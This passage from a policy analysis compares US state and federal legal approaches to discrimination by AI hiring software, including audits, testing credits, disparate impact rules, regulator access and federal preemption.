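New York State has moved towards requiring employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer justifying a practice under the state's amended law must show that no practice with a less discriminatory effect would meet the business need. An employer could hardly show this without having searched for alternatives. Under federal law, the plaintiff must find the alternative.

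Most employers rent their hiring software and cannot retrain it. It would make more sense for the developer to compare models and for the employer to compare only the settings it controls, such as the cutoff. If a developer with 500 customers spent $200,000 on a search, the cost would be $400 per customer. This division answers the practical objection, but not the Justice Department's equal protection argument from the Colorado case.

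California does not require employers to test their software for bias, but testing can help them defend against a discrimination claim. Under employment rules that the state's Civil Rights Council brought into force in October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, their results, and how the employer responded. A lack of testing can count against the employer. Employers must also keep data from their automated decision systems for four years. EU employers must keep a tool's logs for six months, which is much less useful to a plaintiff.

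Giving credit for tests could encourage companies to buy easy ones, like New York's audits of random scores. California's rules reduce this risk because they treat testing only as evidence, so a judge can give a poor test no weight. They may also discourage companies from hiding tests behind attorney-client privilege, as Workday did, since a company that relies on its tests in court generally has to disclose them. But a company with bad results can still keep them secret by giving up the credit.

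### Liability for unequal effects

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected characteristic, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one. The same amendments to the state's Human Rights Act require employers to give notice that they use AI (National Law Review, 2026). In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general disparate impact rules that cover employment, housing and lending, and apply to automated tools.

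The fourteen State Attorneys General, including Illinois's but not New Jersey's, support this kind of liability, though their guidance creates no new obligations. The Illinois amendment does not spell out when an employer can justify a disparity, so a cautious company might remove every disparity to be safe. New Jersey's rules are better on this point because they let an employer defend a practice that it needs. Illinois courts could apply a similar defence, but employers cannot be sure until they do. Neither state requires companies to test their tools, so it is still up to a rejected applicant to suspect that software was the problem.

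Senator Edward Markey first introduced the federal AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, with the support of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The bill would prohibit developers and deployers from using algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. It would also require independent auditors to examine systems that could plausibly cause harm, before and after deployment, and companies to report the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, state attorneys general and the people affected could sue.

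Congress has not passed the bill, but New York State legislators have proposed some similar measures. Fisher Phillips describes bills that would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. A New York State Senate bill would require employers with at least 100 employees to have an impartial auditor assess their tools.

Business groups object strongly to private lawsuits. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a package of New York City AI bills would create substantial litigation risk by combining such suits with fines and whistleblower rewards. He also objected that some duties would depend on standards nobody had yet defined.

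Private lawsuits carry a real risk that companies may settle weak claims. If 50,000 rejected applicants could each claim $1,000, a company with a 10 percent chance of losing would face an expected loss of $5 million, plus legal fees. But when agencies do not enforce a law, as happened with the EEOC and disparate impact, private lawsuits are the only way for people to enforce it. The complaint about standards is easier to address, because Congress could delay lawsuits until the FTC has published acceptable testing methods.

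### Giving regulators access to data and models

A regulator with access to a company's records could investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. It could use selection records to find disparities between groups, and examine the training data and the developer's other models to see whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

New York's auditors have no guaranteed access to any of these. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues add that the employer and its auditor typically cannot examine the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings.

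Companies worry that giving regulators access would expose trade secrets and applicants' personal data. A regulator can keep both confidential, as European authorities must when they examine documents under the AI Act. Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. The comptroller found that New York City's enforcement agency had not consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. Such an agency would gain little from a model's source code, so a law that grants access also needs to pay for people who can use it.

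### Proposals to limit new duties

Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days after receiving notice to fix a violation. A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing.

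Supporters can argue that the Texas rule punishes only deliberate wrongdoing and gives companies no reason to balance their results by race. But it also gives them little reason to check whether a tool works badly for one group. Duke Power could have defended its diploma rule under such a standard, because the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. The best reply is that Texas job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and the state's general employment law. The new law therefore weakens these claims less than its wording might suggest, but it also adds little protection.

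The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its policy. The case for a single national rule is that an employer recruiting across the country now has to comply with Illinois's notice requirements, New York City's audit requirements and California's record-keeping rules. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance as increasingly complex in California alone.

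A congressional override would remove state protections when federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Supporters could reply that Congress can set a national standard at the same time, but that would answer the objection only if the standard included real duties. The effect would also depend on the override's wording. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, New York City's audits would end, but New Jersey's general rules might survive. If it also exempted AI from general discrimination law, an employer could be liable for a biased written exam but not for software that rejected the same people.

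A third option is to rely on existing law, which applies to software and has been interpreted by courts for decades. Burrows defends its value while Congress considers new laws. She cites a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women who had lost trucking jobs because of a test the company could not show was job-related. Opponents of regulation see the same law as a reason not to add more.

Burrows concedes that disparate impact law does not fully address the problem of badly designed AI. The trucking case also depended on a federal agency willing to bring it. Mobley's suit shows that private plaintiffs can make substantial progress without an AI statute, but more than three years after he sued, his lawyers still lack the applicant data they need.

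### The proposals compared

| Approach | Who must look for discrimination | Who sees the result | Who can sue | Equal protection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City audits | Employer, through an auditor | The public | The city | Low |
| Duty to search | Developer, employer or both | A court or regulator | Depends on the statute | Moderate |
| Credit for testing (California) | Nobody, but failure to test can count against an employer | A court, if the employer wants credit | The state and applicants | Low to moderate |
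| Effects rules (Illinois, New Jersey) | Nobody before a complaint | The parties and investigators | The state and individuals | Moderate |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Developer and deployer, with outside auditors | The FTC | The FTC, states and individuals | Moderate |
| Regulator access | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Low |
| Intent only (Texas) | Nobody | The attorney general, if he investigates | The attorney general | Very low |
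| Federal override | Nobody, unless Congress adds a duty | Depends on the laws left in force | Depends on the laws left in force | Very low |
| Existing law alone | Plaintiffs and agencies | The parties, after discovery | Individuals and agencies | Moderate for disparate impact |

The last column is a prediction, since the Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate impact liability violates equal protection. The Trump administration cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about an electoral district that a state had drawn by race. Burrows responds that the state deliberately drew the district by race, whereas Title VII's disparate impact rules protect workers of every race. This distinction is sound, but it does not settle how a court would treat a company that chooses a model because of its racial results.

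A ruling against disparate impact liability would threaten the effects rules, the AI Civil Rights Act and the duty to search. Duties to measure and publish would be safer, but after such a ruling a low impact ratio would have little legal consequence unless it helped to prove intent. Under current law, a plaintiff can use an employer's published ratio to start a disparate impact case, so New York City's audits would be more useful if the city required each employer to publish its own figures and checked which employers failed to post them.
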